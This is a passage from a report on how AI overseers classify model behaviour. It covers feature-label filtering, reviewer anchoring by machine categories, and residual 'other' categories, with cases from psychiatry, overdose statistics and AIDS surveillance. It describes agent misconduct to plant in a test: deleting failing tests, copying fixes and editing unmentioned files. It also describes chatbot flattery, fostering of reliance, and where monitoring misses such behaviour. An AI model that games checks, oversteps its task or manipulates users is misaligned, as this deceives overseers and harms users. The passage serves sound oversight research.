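The remaining option is to discard bad labels, as Meng and colleagues did to get clean training data. A judge model read up to 12 of each feature's strongest examples and rated, from 1 to 5, how consistent the examples were and how specific the label was. Features that passed went through a stricter second round. To be kept, a feature needed at least 4 on both ratings, and its label had to fit at least seven-eighths of the examples. The researchers checked 50 of the surviving labels by hand and found them generally sound. But the filter used only the strongest examples,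 so a label could pass and still misdescribe the feature's weaker activity.

Filtering also removes most of a dictionary's features. In the dictionary where Meng and colleagues had checked 200 features by hand, the sizes of their training and test sets imply that fewer than 27,000 of about 262,000 features passed. A catalogue limited to these would be much more trustworthy, but it would leave out about nine in ten features, which the model would still use.

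The filter would also remove some kinds of features more than others. The researchers noticed that good labels were more common among the dictionary's lower-numbered features, which its training prioritises for reconstructing activations. Rarely active features are harder to describe, and Li and colleagues had the most trouble with those that activated less than once per 100,000. The invented-employer concept, at ten appearances per million, would be right at that limit. Even if the dictionary included it, the filter might well remove it.

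An overseer who searches the filtered catalogue and finds nothing has therefore learned little. In the earlier example of a dictionary that includes 60% of a model's concepts, if one in ten features kept its label, a failed search would lower the auditor's suspicion from 50% to 48%, rather than to 29%. Developers could avoid some of this loss by keeping the rejected features in the catalogue without names. Overseers would have more than 230,000 unnamed entries, but they could see when one became unusually active and read the texts that activated it.

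## Do suggested categories change what human reviewers notice?

Reviewers can correct a poor category by reading the transcripts behind it, unless seeing the category first has changed what they look for. Experiments suggest that this happens to people who sort interviews, who tend to adopt the categories a machine offers and add fewer of their own. Psychologists call this anchoring. There is much less evidence about people who review AI systems, though in one experiment machine-written tests made them faster and more accurate.

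### Four policy experts

In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts analysed hour-long interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert first drew up a list of topics from an assigned interview. Two worked unaided, while the other two received 22 topics suggested by a GPT-4 model, which had already marked where each topic came up in their interviews.

The unaided experts listed 14 and 21 topics, and the aided ones 14 and 12. The unaided pair then agreed on a joint list of 27 topics, and the aided pair on one of 12. The joint lists exaggerate the difference, because the unaided pair kept every topic either of them had found, while the aided pair cut theirs down. But most of the aided experts' topics came from the machine's list, and they mostly edited by grouping or deleting suggestions instead of adding topics.

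All four experts then discussed both lists and settled on 20 final topics. Eight matched a machine topic exactly, and seven merged or divided machine topics. The other five were absent from the machine's list: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, academia, and policing and surveillance. Four of those five covered 6% or less of the first set of interviews, but civil society advocacy covered 16.4%, so rarity doesn't explain every omission. The experts firmly defended policing and surveillance despite its small share. The two experts who worked without the machine's suggestions had considered all five topics important, so the final list might have left them out if all four had started from those suggestions.

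In the second stage, the experts used the 20 topics to label each paragraph of four other interviews. Each expert labelled one interview without the machine's help and checked the machine's labels on another, so every interview had one unaided and one aided version, by different experts.

| Machine's labels compared with the experts' | Experts working alone | Experts who had seen the labels |
|---|---|---|
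| Precision (share of the machine's labels that the expert also gave) | 44.0% | 71.4% |
| Recall (share of the expert's labels that the machine also gave) | 57.7% | 79.5% |
| Experts' speed, words per minute | 96.4 | 225.0 |

All four experts agreed more with the machine's labels when they had seen them, although for one expert the increase was tiny. One expert worked 18% faster with suggestions, and another worked almost four times as fast. The average speed gain leaves out the fourth expert, who was interrupted.

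### Agreement after exposure

Both columns of the table score the same model on the same four interviews. Only the experts' answers differ, so a developer who measured precision after showing people the labels would report 71% for a model that scored 44% against independent judgement.

Suppose a reviewer accepts a share s of the suggestions without thinking about them and judges the rest as they would alone, agreeing with a share p. The measured precision is then

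s + (1 − s)p

If p is 44%, the reviewer would need to accept only about half the suggestions without thinking (s = 0.49) for precision to reach 71.4%. At the same s, precision would still be 54% for a model whose labels the reviewer would independently endorse only 10% of the time.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the experts were anchored, because the suggestions were the only thing that changed. This shows that the suggestions caused the extra agreement, but that agreement wasn't necessarily mistaken. The suggestions may have reminded the experts of topics they had overlooked, in which case the second column would be the more accurate one.

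The published figures allow a partial test of this. If P is the precision and R the recall, then for every 100 labels from the machine, the number that only the expert gave is

100 · P(1/R − 1)

Working this out for each interview and averaging gives:

| Expert's labels per 100 machine labels | Working alone | After seeing suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Also given by the machine | 44 | 71 |
| Given only by the expert | 31 | 19 |

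The suggestions did more than fill gaps in the experts' labelling. The number of labels that only the experts gave fell from 31 by more than a third, and it fell in all four interviews. Some experts may have stopped looking once a paragraph had a plausible label. They may also have replaced their own labels with machine labels they thought were better, which could be an improvement. The study had no independent set of correct answers to settle this.

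The study involved only four experts, one subject area and an early GPT-4 model, and none of the documents came from an AI system. Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, but their test treats each paragraph as a separate observation. The result is therefore strong evidence that these four experts' labels differed between the two conditions, but only weak evidence that other experts' labels would.

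### Larger experiments

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a much larger test with 410 paid online workers. In the main experiment, people labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, using a codebook that community workers had written. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

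Reviewers who had not seen GPT-4's labels chose 40% of them by majority, compared with 81–87% among reviewers who had seen them, depending on how the screen presented the labels. Telling reviewers that the suggestions came from an AI did not remove the effect. When Schroeder and colleagues treated the labels chosen with GPT-4's help as the correct answers, GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, rose from .47 to .79. The score of a model from Meta rose by about as much.

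The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. "Basing decisions on data" went from the rarest personal motive for getting vaccinated, with 4 excerpts when workers had no suggestions, to a tie for second place, with 19 when they did. Everyone's codebook already included the category, so the suggestions changed how often workers used it. The extra 15 excerpts could be cases that unaided workers missed, or cases where the suggestions led aided workers to apply the category where it didn't fit. The experiment can't distinguish the two.

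Adding reviewers won't necessarily correct for the influence of suggested labels. When the suggestions were highlighted on the screen, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38%. Agreement usually counts as a sign of quality, but Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that it can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion.

In Schroeder and colleagues' study, workers who saw suggestions were no faster than those who didn't, though they also had to spend time rating the suggestions. The large gain in speed among the policy experts may therefore not occur in other settings. The aided workers felt that they understood the task better, but they failed basic comprehension questions about as often as the others.

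Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each figure appeared with the words "according to the AI", but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves and deliberately made some wrong.

| Error in the suggested figure | How often reviewers caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or type of emission | about 77% |
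| Breaks the rules on what to count | 31% |

An error in a category is more like the last kind, because the reviewer has to understand a definition to see that a case doesn't fit. However, everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so the 31% may reflect the difficulty of the rules more than any anchoring. In one table, the suggestion was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge and only 21% of people judged it correctly.

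Some obvious remedies did not work. Reviewers were no more alert after the first three suggestions were all wrong, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% of reviewers made no difference. Reviewers who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer of them. Reviewers with a low opinion of AI were more accurate than those with a high opinion of it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures.

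These results matter for oversight methods that take the reviewer's judgement as correct. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, describe how to choose which AI decisions to send to a person while keeping the share of errors that nobody reviews below a chosen limit. They assume that the person corrects every error they review. If the limit is 10% and reviewers catch only 31% of the errors they see, the share that survives is

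0.10 + 0.90 × 0.69 ≈ 0.72

Even if reviewers catch 82%, 26% of the errors remain. Experts would probably do better than online workers on a difficult task, but a developer would have to measure this before relying on the guarantee.

### What machines tend to suggest

Machines often produce fewer and broader categories than people would have chosen, which matters if reviewers move towards them. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), a human analyst made 65 detailed codes under 7 headings, while language models made 22 codes under 10 headings from the same interviews. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) also reports that a model produced fewer and larger themes than people did.

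Broader categories are not always worse. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators preferred machine-generated codes to human ones in 58 of 95 blind comparisons. They found the machine's codes concise and specific, but praised the human codes for their depth. Reviewers may therefore have good reasons to accept a suggested category, though a clear label could also be easy to accept when it leaves something out.

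Bias is a more serious problem than breadth. In a large sample, random errors tend to cancel out, but errors that depend on who is speaking do not. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, looked for such errors in interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews, and the researchers compared their codes with those of GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models.

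The language models assigned most codes too often. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as common in GPT-3.5's. For many codes, the errors were also related to characteristics such as refugee status or the sex of the eldest child. In GPT-3.5's codes, parents were more likely to have low educational ambitions for sons, but the sociologists' codes did not support this pattern. Small models trained on the sociologists' codes made fewer errors, and Ashwin and colleagues found evidence of bias in these models for only one of the 19 codes.

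Although the study appeared in a journal in 2026, these figures come from 2023 models. Newer models apply a fixed codebook better. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models on 150 artificial statements written as if by people in refugee camps, and found that several were about as reliable as experienced human coders. The models still varied in how well they recognised needs outside the predefined categories.

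None of these comparisons measured what happens when people review biased codes. If reviewers respond as they did in the anchoring experiments, they will correct some errors and accept others, and their approval will make people less likely to suspect the bias that remains. An overseer comparing complaints from two groups of users could then report a difference that the model introduced.

### Reviews of AI agents

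Machine-written material can also help reviewers. In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 18 software engineering students review updates to an agent's skills, which are reusable instructions for particular kinds of task. For each update, a student judged whether certain earlier behaviours still worked. The students made 1,080 judgements with three amounts of information, and the researchers ran the updated skills to find the right answers.

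| What reviewers saw | Median time | Harmless updates flagged | Harmful updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changes only | 95.2 seconds | 24.6% | 18.0% |
| The changes and three records of agents' runs | 82.7 seconds | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| The changes and machine-written tests, with results | 61.4 seconds | 6.8% | 7.4% |

Both kinds of error fell, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the published rates of right and wrong judgements do not add up to 100%. The tests may have helped because each one describes a specific behaviour and shows whether it still occurs, which gives a reviewer much more to check than a topic label does.

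The researchers asked the students only about behaviours specified in advance, so the experiment can't show whether the tests distracted the students from other behaviours. The tests also had gaps. In one case, an update restricted a skill to a single customer, and the automatic system approved it because none of its eight tests involved another customer. A reviewer relying on those results would have seen eight passes and no sign of the problem.

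In other work on agents, people see the machine's verdict before forming their own. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a process in which an auditor edits a draft report that already contains a verdict and labels. Another program then groups the finished reports by type of failure. If the draft anchors the auditor's judgement, the groups will reflect that influence.

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026), one of the researchers reviewed 90 records of agents solving arithmetic problems. The researcher could see the automatic labels, and confirmed all of them in one step for 67 of the records. The labels may have anchored the researcher's judgement, or they may have been right.

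The reviewer did challenge the label for whether an agent had checked its work. The program counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. The reviewer's chance-corrected agreement with the program on this label was .29 (Cohen's kappa). Two annotators who saw no labels agreed with the program no better (.28 and −.18), and their agreement with each other was .29. So seeing the labels did not stop this reviewer from finding a fault. But the reviewer was looking for faults in the labels and chose which records to read, while the annotators worked on a random sample, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing labels.

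Researchers can keep an AI judge's verdict from influencing a human reviewer by hiding it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a study of agents that do more than the user asked, did this for 30 transcripts. The annotator saw the definition of a behaviour but not the judge's verdict on whether it had occurred. This made the check on the judge fairer, but the annotator still knew which behaviour to look for.

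### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given people the same AI transcripts or features with and without category labels and recorded what they noticed. Such an experiment would need to compare behaviours that the labels name with behaviours they don't. Its designers would also need to know what the material contained, so they could plant the behaviours themselves. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) takes this approach in a different setting, planting errors in an AI-written research paper that people review with or without an AI audit tool.

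Researchers could test the effect of taxonomies by taking 80 records of agents fixing software and planting eight kinds of misconduct in two records each. The misconduct might include copying a finished fix, deleting a failing test and changing a file that the user did not mention. One group of reviewers would get a taxonomy that names four of the behaviours, a second group would get one that names the other four, and a third would get the records without a taxonomy. In both taxonomies, the records with unnamed behaviours would appear under accurate but ordinary headings, such as "Editing code". Each behaviour would be named for some reviewers and unnamed for others, so differences in how easy the behaviours are to spot would not distort the comparison.

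All reviewers would have the same amount of time and would write down anything they thought the developer should know. They would not be asked whether a particular behaviour had occurred, because the question would reveal the answer. Raters who did not know which group a reviewer belonged to would then match the notes to the planted behaviours and count false alarms. The table gives invented results that would support three different conclusions.

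| Share of planted behaviours that reviewers report | Named in the taxonomy | Not named | No taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxonomy helps only with what it names | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| It also frees time to find other things | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| It draws attention away from other things | 70% | 20% | 40% |

Even in the last case, the taxonomy could be worth having. If it leaves a share u of all misconduct unnamed, reviewers who use it find 70% − 50% × u of the total, which is more than 40% as long as u is below 0.6. But that calculation weights all behaviours equally. An overseer who thinks the unnamed behaviours are likely to be the most dangerous would accept a lower total to find more of them.

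The experiment would not have to be very large. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20%, the usual standard, requires about 80 observations in each group. Each reviewer with a taxonomy provides four, one for each unnamed behaviour, so 20 reviewers would be enough if all the observations were independent. But some people are more observant than others, so each person's results will be correlated. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the experiment would need about 32 reviewers with a taxonomy and a similar number without one. Using more than eight behaviours would make the result easier to generalise.

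A taxonomy can change how reviewers read a record and which records they open. To separate these effects, the researchers could first have all reviewers read the same records in the same order, then repeat the experiment and let reviewers use the headings to choose which records to read. They could also add a group that reads some records and takes notes before seeing the taxonomy. If this group found as many behaviours outside the taxonomy as the group that never saw it, developers would have an easy remedy for anchoring.

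To test the effect of feature labels, researchers could show reviewers the same texts that activate a feature, with an accurate label, a plausible but wrong label or no label. For the invented feature that responds to polite phrases, the wrong label would be "agreeing with the user". Reviewers would describe what the texts have in common and predict whether the feature is active on new ones, including a polite letter of complaint. If reviewers who saw the wrong label made the wrong prediction about the letter more often than those who saw no label, the label would have made them worse at understanding the feature.

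## What happens to cases that fit no category?

When none of the suggested categories fits a case, a reviewer can often put it under "other", and so can a language model if its instructions allow it. This keeps such cases out of the named categories, but an overseer will learn about them only if someone later reads the cases under "other".

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star thought that people seldom examine a residual category because it is so convenient. In *Residual Categories* (2010), she writes that people treat such categories "as resources, not topics". An official sorting job titles, for example, can put an awkward one under "not elsewhere classified" and move on, and nobody's work then requires looking at that title again.

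Cases that fit no category also end up together for unrelated reasons. A survey might have a code for incoherent answers that doesn't record why they were incoherent. Star notes that such an answer could come from someone with Alzheimer's disease, someone who speaks another language or someone who is tired of surveys.

Rules that set a minimum number of cases for a category can also make important cases residual. The official classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand had 77 categories for jobs "not elsewhere classified", and it put a job there if too few people did it. By that rule, Star points out, the prime minister would be a residual case, and a health service with a similar rule would treat a few cases of bubonic plague the same way. Clio also sets a minimum cluster size, regardless of how much a case matters.

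Star argues from examples, which can't show how often residual categories contain something important. Records from psychiatry and public health come closer to measuring it.

### The most common eating disorder

Psychiatrists in many countries use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), and its fourth edition named two eating disorders. People with anorexia nervosa are severely underweight and afraid of gaining weight, while people with bulimia nervosa binge and then try to compensate, for instance by vomiting. Anyone else with a clinically serious eating disorder received the diagnosis "eating disorder not otherwise specified".

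*The severity and status of eating disorder NOS* (Fairburn, Cooper and colleagues, 2007) reports on 170 consecutive patients at clinics in Oxford and Leicester. Eight had anorexia, 60 had bulimia and the other 102 (60%) had the residual diagnosis, eating disorder not otherwise specified (NOS). The patients with NOS had been ill for more than eight years on average, and they closely resembled those with bulimia. The patients with bulimia drank more alcohol and were slightly more concerned about their shape and weight, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the other measures.

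Researchers had nevertheless paid the diagnosis little attention. In *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)*, Fairburn and Bohn (2005) found no treatment studies except on one small subgroup. They thought that people wrongly assumed the condition was mild and rare, and that funders did not consider it a priority. In some places, the residual label limited patients' access to treatment or reimbursement.

Clinicians made the diagnosis by ruling out anorexia and bulimia. The manual listed no features that a patient had to have, so researchers had no agreed way to count cases outside clinics.

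Fairburn and Bohn also warn that ignoring the residual diagnosis may have inflated recovery rates for the named disorders. A patient who cuts down from two binges a week to one no longer meets the fourth edition's criteria for bulimia, but may still be ill. A study that doesn't check for the residual diagnosis could record this patient as recovered.

An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose complaints about a chatbot's flattery fall from 200 a month to 120 after an update, while complaints under "other" rise from 100 to 170. The total for the two categories has fallen by only ten, so the developer could be wrong to conclude that the update prevented 80 complaints. The chatbot may now be flattering people in a way that the category's definition doesn't cover.

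### What changed when DSM-5 named another disorder

DSM-5, published in 2013, made binge eating disorder a separate diagnosis for people who binge repeatedly without the extreme weight control of anorexia or bulimia. It also relaxed the criteria for those two diagnoses.

Naming binge eating disorder could not by itself have emptied the residual category. Only seven of the 102 residual patients in Oxford and Leicester had the disorder, so moving them out would have reduced the category from 60.0% to 55.9% of all patients. Fairburn and colleagues also tried relaxing the other criteria, for example by dropping the rule that women with anorexia must have stopped menstruating. No single change made much difference, and a combination of changes still left half of all patients in the residual category. When the researchers also counted any episode of uncontrolled eating as a binge, however little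 the patient ate, 36.5% remained. Most residual patients had features of both anorexia and bulimia in combinations that neither definition described, rather than narrowly missing a diagnosis.

Estimates of the share of patients left in the residual category under DSM-5 vary widely, even for one service in Melbourne. *A retrospective study of the impact of DSM-5* (Caudle, Pang and colleagues, 2015) applied DSM-IV and DSM-5 to the records of 285 patients there, and the residual share fell from 34.7% to 11.2%. Sixty-five patients moved to anorexia, 49 of whom had not met the old rule on menstruation. Nobody in the sample had binge eating disorder, so it did not contribute to the fall. But *What is OSFED?* (Jenkins, Mancuso and colleagues, 2021) studied 390 patients from the same service and put 33.8% in the residual category under DSM-5, with only 3.3% having binge eating disorder.

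The studies differed in both their samples and their methods. Caudle and colleagues read clinical notes and used judgement, so they could diagnose anorexia in someone who had lost weight rapidly but was not underweight by the usual cut-off. Jenkins and colleagues applied fixed rules to patients' questionnaire answers. The size of a residual category can therefore depend heavily on how people apply the definitions.

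Jenkins and colleagues then clustered the residual patients, expecting one group who mainly binged and purged and another who mainly restricted their food. Their method finds dense groups and, unlike k-means, can leave isolated cases out. Among the 104 patients with complete answers, it found two groups of 25 patients each and left the other 54 in neither. The two groups did not match the prediction. One had a lower average weight and reported less restriction and less concern about shape and weight, but both reported similar amounts of bingeing.

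The researchers suggest that the questionnaire may have missed the characteristics that matter, such as a patient's stage of development or earlier symptoms. Another possible explanation is that symptoms vary gradually from patient to patient, so there may be no natural boundary to find. This would fit the earlier British results, in which Fairburn and colleagues clustered all 170 patients by their symptoms and found two groups that differed in severity, each with about the same proportions of bulimia and residual diagnoses. An overseer who clusters the cases in "other" and gets no clear groups shouldn't conclude that the cases are unimportant.

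### Overdose deaths with no drug named

In the United States, about a quarter of the death certificates for drug overdoses in 2012 did not name a drug, so statisticians could not count those deaths towards any particular drug. Ruhm (2016), in *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012*, estimated what complete certificates would have shown. The certificates mentioned opioid painkillers, a category that included oxycodone but not heroin, in 38.6% of the year's 41,502 overdose deaths. Ruhm's adjusted figure was 54.3%, or about 6,500 more deaths.

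The simplest way to make such a correction is reallocation, which assumes that the unspecified deaths resemble the others. Suppose there are 1,000 overdose deaths. The certificates name no drug in 250 cases, and 450 of the other 750 involve opioids, which is 60%. Applying the same percentage to the 250 adds 150 deaths:

450 + 250 × (450/750) = 600

*Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose* (Slavova, Delcher and colleagues, 2019) describes a national estimate that used this method for each state and year. The estimate suggested that official figures had missed about 70,000 accidental opioid deaths between 1999 and 2015.

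Reallocation can also correct a misleading trend. South Carolina's recorded death rate from prescription opioids roughly doubled from 4.7 per 100,000 people in 2013 to 9.3 in 2014. But the state had started collecting drug names more thoroughly, and the share of overdose death certificates that named a drug rose from 57.7% to 94.4%. Dividing each year's rate by that year's share gives about 8.1 and 9.9, a rise of roughly a fifth. Most of the apparent increase came from deaths that would previously have been recorded without naming a drug.

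### When the unspecified cases are different

Reallocation fails if the unspecified cases differ from the rest. In the example with 1,000 deaths, the correct total depends on how many of the 250 unspecified deaths involved opioids:

| Share of unspecified deaths that involved opioids | Total opioid deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 450 |
| 20% | 500 |
| 60%, as reallocation assumes | 600 |
| 90% | 675 |
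| All | 700 |

There are good reasons to expect a difference. Slavova and colleagues report that states with a centralised medical examiner's office named drugs on 92% of certificates on average, compared with 62% in states that relied on local coroners. The unspecified deaths therefore come disproportionately from certain places, where people may also use different drugs. In an invented case, the 1,000 deaths are split evenly between a city and a rural area:

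| | Deaths with a drug named | Of these, opioid deaths | Unspecified deaths | Opioid deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 450 | 225 (50%) | 50 | 25 |
| Rural area | 300 | 225 (75%) | 200 | 150 |

Reallocating within each area adds 175 deaths instead of 150, for a total of 625. The overall calculation was too low because most of the unspecified deaths occurred where opioids were more common.

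For this reason, Ruhm used a more elaborate method, a statistical model that related the drugs on each certificate to the dead person's age, sex, education and other characteristics, and to how often certificates in that county named a drug. Ruhm then calculated what the model would predict if every county always named one. Simple reallocation for the whole country would have given about 51% instead of 54.3%. If all the additional deaths in Ruhm's estimate came from the unspecified certificates, opioid painkillers would have been involved in about 65% of the deaths on those certificates, compared with 51% of the others.

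Some of that difference may not be real, because counties that always name a drug may also list more drugs per death, which would raise the estimate. Ruhm acknowledges that the results could be wrong if something the model leaves out affects both drug use and how a county completes its death certificates. Slavova and colleagues consider the assumptions behind both methods reasonable but hard to verify.

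The problem is also much worse in some states than others. According to Scientific American, a later adjustment more than doubled the seven-year count of apparent opioid deaths in Alabama, Indiana, Louisiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. Ruhm had listed all five among the states that named drugs least often.

Reallocation also cannot reveal a new category, because it divides the unspecified cases among existing categories in proportion to their known sizes. When Kentucky began testing routinely for gabapentin, a non-opioid drug, the share of overdose victims in whom examiners found it rose from 2.9% in 2013 to 17% in 2014. Reallocating the 2013 results could not have predicted this increase. Likewise, an overseer who divides the "other" cases among known types of misconduct will increase the counts for those types without finding a new one.

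### "None of the above" in an induced taxonomy

Software that derives its own categories can still produce a residual one, as it did for the therapy chatbot with 12 machine-generated categories. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* how they made the categories for a revised version of their study. A language model extracted 37,453 short descriptions of techniques from the chatbot's conversations, and k-means sorted these into 70 clusters. A model then proposed categories from a batch of 200 descriptions and revised them over 15 more rounds.

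Each batch included descriptions from every cluster in turn, so a small cluster received about as much attention as a large one. This helps a rare technique if it has its own cluster. But 16 batches of 200 contain only 3,200 descriptions, fewer than one in ten of the total. *TnT-LLM*, the method the researchers adapted, can also stop early. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) describes a version that stops when three rounds in a row fail to improve the taxonomy's score. A technique that would have appeared only in a later batch then cannot get its own category, so it would naturally fall into the residual category.

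Hull and colleagues could test the named categories by asking whether two models agreed that a technique was present, or by showing excerpts to psychologists. They could not test "none of the above" in either way, because a residual category describes nothing to look for, and they left it out of their analysis. The old eating disorder diagnosis had the same problem because it had no positive criteria.

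Including a "none of the above" category would probably have revealed little. The researchers divided the conversations into segments of six chatbot turns and allowed several labels per segment. One label, "Empathic validation and affirmation", covered praise, encouragement and expressions of hope, and it applied to about 96% of the segments. At most about 4% could have been "none of the above". If the chatbot praised a user and then encouraged them to rely on it instead of their friends, the segment would be labelled for the praise and would not count as "none of the above", even if no category covered the second behaviour.

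It would be better to ask of each segment whether the chatbot did anything that the list does not describe. Reviewers could check the answers by reading the segments marked "yes" and a sample of those marked "no". The study's psychologists each judged 55 excerpts, but for each excerpt they said only whether one named technique was present.

### Taxonomies with no residual category

Many systems, including k-means and Clio's hierarchy, have no residual category. They assign cases that belong nowhere to the named categories, so an overseer may not notice even a rapid increase in such cases.

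Suppose a company receives 940 reports a month that fit one of its ten categories and 60 that fit none. The next month, the 60 triple to 180 and nothing else changes.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| With a residual category: each named category | 94 | 94 |
| With a residual category: "other" | 60 | 180 |
| Without one, if the 60 or 180 spread evenly: each named category | 100 | 112 |

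The overseer sees "other" triple if the taxonomy has a residual category, but if the unfitting reports are instead spread evenly across the other categories, each grows by 12. Chance alone typically changes a count of about 100 by around 14 from one month to the next, so no single category would look unusual. The total would rise by 12%, but this would look like a busier month. If all the unfitting reports went to the same category, the increase would be obvious but mislabelled.

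A residual category can also be overused. A model may put any difficult case there, and a clustering method that can reject cases may reject too many. Jenkins and colleagues' method, for example, left out more than half the patients. The designer has to decide how poor a fit is acceptable. A strict rule gives cleaner categories but leaves more cases in the residual one, so two residual categories are comparable only if the designers used the same rule.

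### Reading a residual category

The size of a residual category limits how wrong the other counts can be. If the named cases are classified correctly, the true number of any named type lies between its current count and that count plus the entire residual category. In the overdose example, this range is 450 to 700. An overseer can then check whether a conclusion holds at both ends. *Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA* (2026) tested one extreme by counting every unspecified overdose as an opioid death, and its main results did not change. *Using Poison Center Exposure Calls to Predict Methadone Poisoning Deaths* varied the share of unspecified deaths attributed to methadone from 0% to 100%, in steps of five percentage points.

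If many cases fit no category, that is a reason to question the categories, as it was for eating disorders. If few do, the categories may cover nearly everything, or one of them may be so broad that almost any case fits, as in the therapy study. Cases that the model skips need to be counted separately, because many passages in the eight-model codebook study received no category.

Growth in "other" can indicate new behaviour, but only if the sorting method has stayed the same. If a developer replaces the model that assigns categories, "other" may shrink and several kinds of misconduct may appear to increase, as prescription opioid deaths did in South Carolina. The developer can check by running the old and new models on the same month's records. Gradual changes are harder to notice. Nationally, the share of overdose certificates that named a drug rose from 75% in 2011 to 85% in 2016, according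 to figures that Slavova and colleagues cite. If nothing else had changed, that would have raised the recorded count for a typical drug by about 13%.

An overseer can learn what the residual category contains by comparing its cases with the named ones on details the system records for both, such as language, product, date or model version. If most cases under "other" are in Serbian, the labelling model may be poor at labelling Serbian text. If most come from one customer, there may be a new use or a new problem. The overseer should also compare severity, since doctors discovered how ill the residual patients were only by giving them the same assessments as everyone else. It also helps to record why each case is residual, because "too short to judge", "fits two categories" and "fits none" call for different responses, and only cases that fit none suggest that a category is missing.

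None of this replaces reading the cases. If a type of case makes up a share s of the residue, the chance that a random sample of n cases includes at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

A sample of 59 cases that fit no category has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a type that makes up 5% of them. For a type that makes up 1%, the overseer would need to read 299 cases to have the same chance.

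Reading the cases that fit no category can be far more efficient than reading records at random. Suppose 10,000 conversations include 30 requests for a reference from an invented employer, and the model puts all 30 among 500 conversations under "other". Someone who reads 50 random conversations from the 500 has a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the requests, compared with 14% for someone who reads 50 from the full 10,000. The reader still has to recognise what is wrong with the request.

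A random sample can also replace the assumption behind reallocation. Suppose examiners could retest 50 of the 250 unspecified deaths, chosen at random, and found opioids in 40 of them, or 80%. The estimated total would be 650, with a 95% confidence interval of about 625–675. That is much narrower than the original range of 450–700, and it excludes the 600 that simple reallocation gave. Examiners may be unable to retest deaths that happened years ago, but an AI developer can reread the transcripts it has kept.

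The sample has to be random, because reading only the longest or most alarming cases can't show the overseer how common anything is in the "other" category. Even a perfect sample covers only cases that reached that category. If the model had labelled the 30 invented references "employment references", the overseer could read everything under "other" and find none of them.

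## What have missing categories hidden in the past, and how did it come to light?

If a system files a problem under the wrong name, or never records it, something outside the classification has to draw attention to it. For the US AIDS statistics it was pressure from patients and their lawyers, for the Antarctic ozone hole it was a second instrument, and for reports of illness after a vaccine it was a new analysis of old data. In each case the new view had its own distortions.

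### Illnesses missing from the AIDS definition

HIV destroys CD4 cells, the white blood cells that coordinate the immune response, and AIDS is the late stage of the infection. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, counts AIDS cases using a written definition. From 1987, people with HIV counted as AIDS cases only if they had one of 23 listed conditions, mostly infections and cancers that are rare in people with healthy immune systems.

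Critics argued that the list reflected the illnesses of gay men, in whom doctors first noticed the epidemic, and left out those of women and people who injected drugs. A congressional subcommittee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, to investigate. OTA's *The CDC's Case Definition of AIDS* (1992) cites small studies and case reports in which women with HIV had more gynaecological disease than other women. There was also evidence that infected drug users were more likely to have tuberculosis of the lungs and bacterial pneumonia.

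The Social Security Administration also used the definition to decide who was too ill to work, so it affected people's incomes. *Litigating Risk*, a chapter on the campaign to change the definition, describes a lawsuit that the lawyer Terry McGovern filed in October 1990 for women who had been refused benefits. One of them, Sandra, had worsening pelvic inflammatory disease and had been hospitalised, but officials repeatedly turned her down. Hundreds of activists protested in Washington on the day McGovern filed the suit.

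The CDC was reluctant to add illnesses. It argued that a longer list would make reporting harder, and that conditions such as pelvic inflammatory disease were hard to diagnose objectively and also occurred in people without HIV. In November 1991 it proposed instead counting anyone with HIV whose blood had fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microlitre. *The consensus statement*, an account of the negotiations, quotes the three additions that activists requested at a public meeting in September 1992: cervical cancer, tuberculosis of the lungs and recurrent bacterial pneumonia.

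The CDC added all three, with some restrictions, and the new definition took effect in January 1993. Castro, Ward and colleagues explain the choices in *1993 Revised Classification System for HIV Infection and Expanded Surveillance Case Definition*. Pneumonia counted only if a patient had it at least twice in a year, because repeated episodes were more closely linked to immune damage. In one CDC project, 13.3% of infected people with low CD4 counts had a single episode in a year, compared with 3.2% of those with higher counts. For repeated episodes, the figures were 2.8% and 0.14%.

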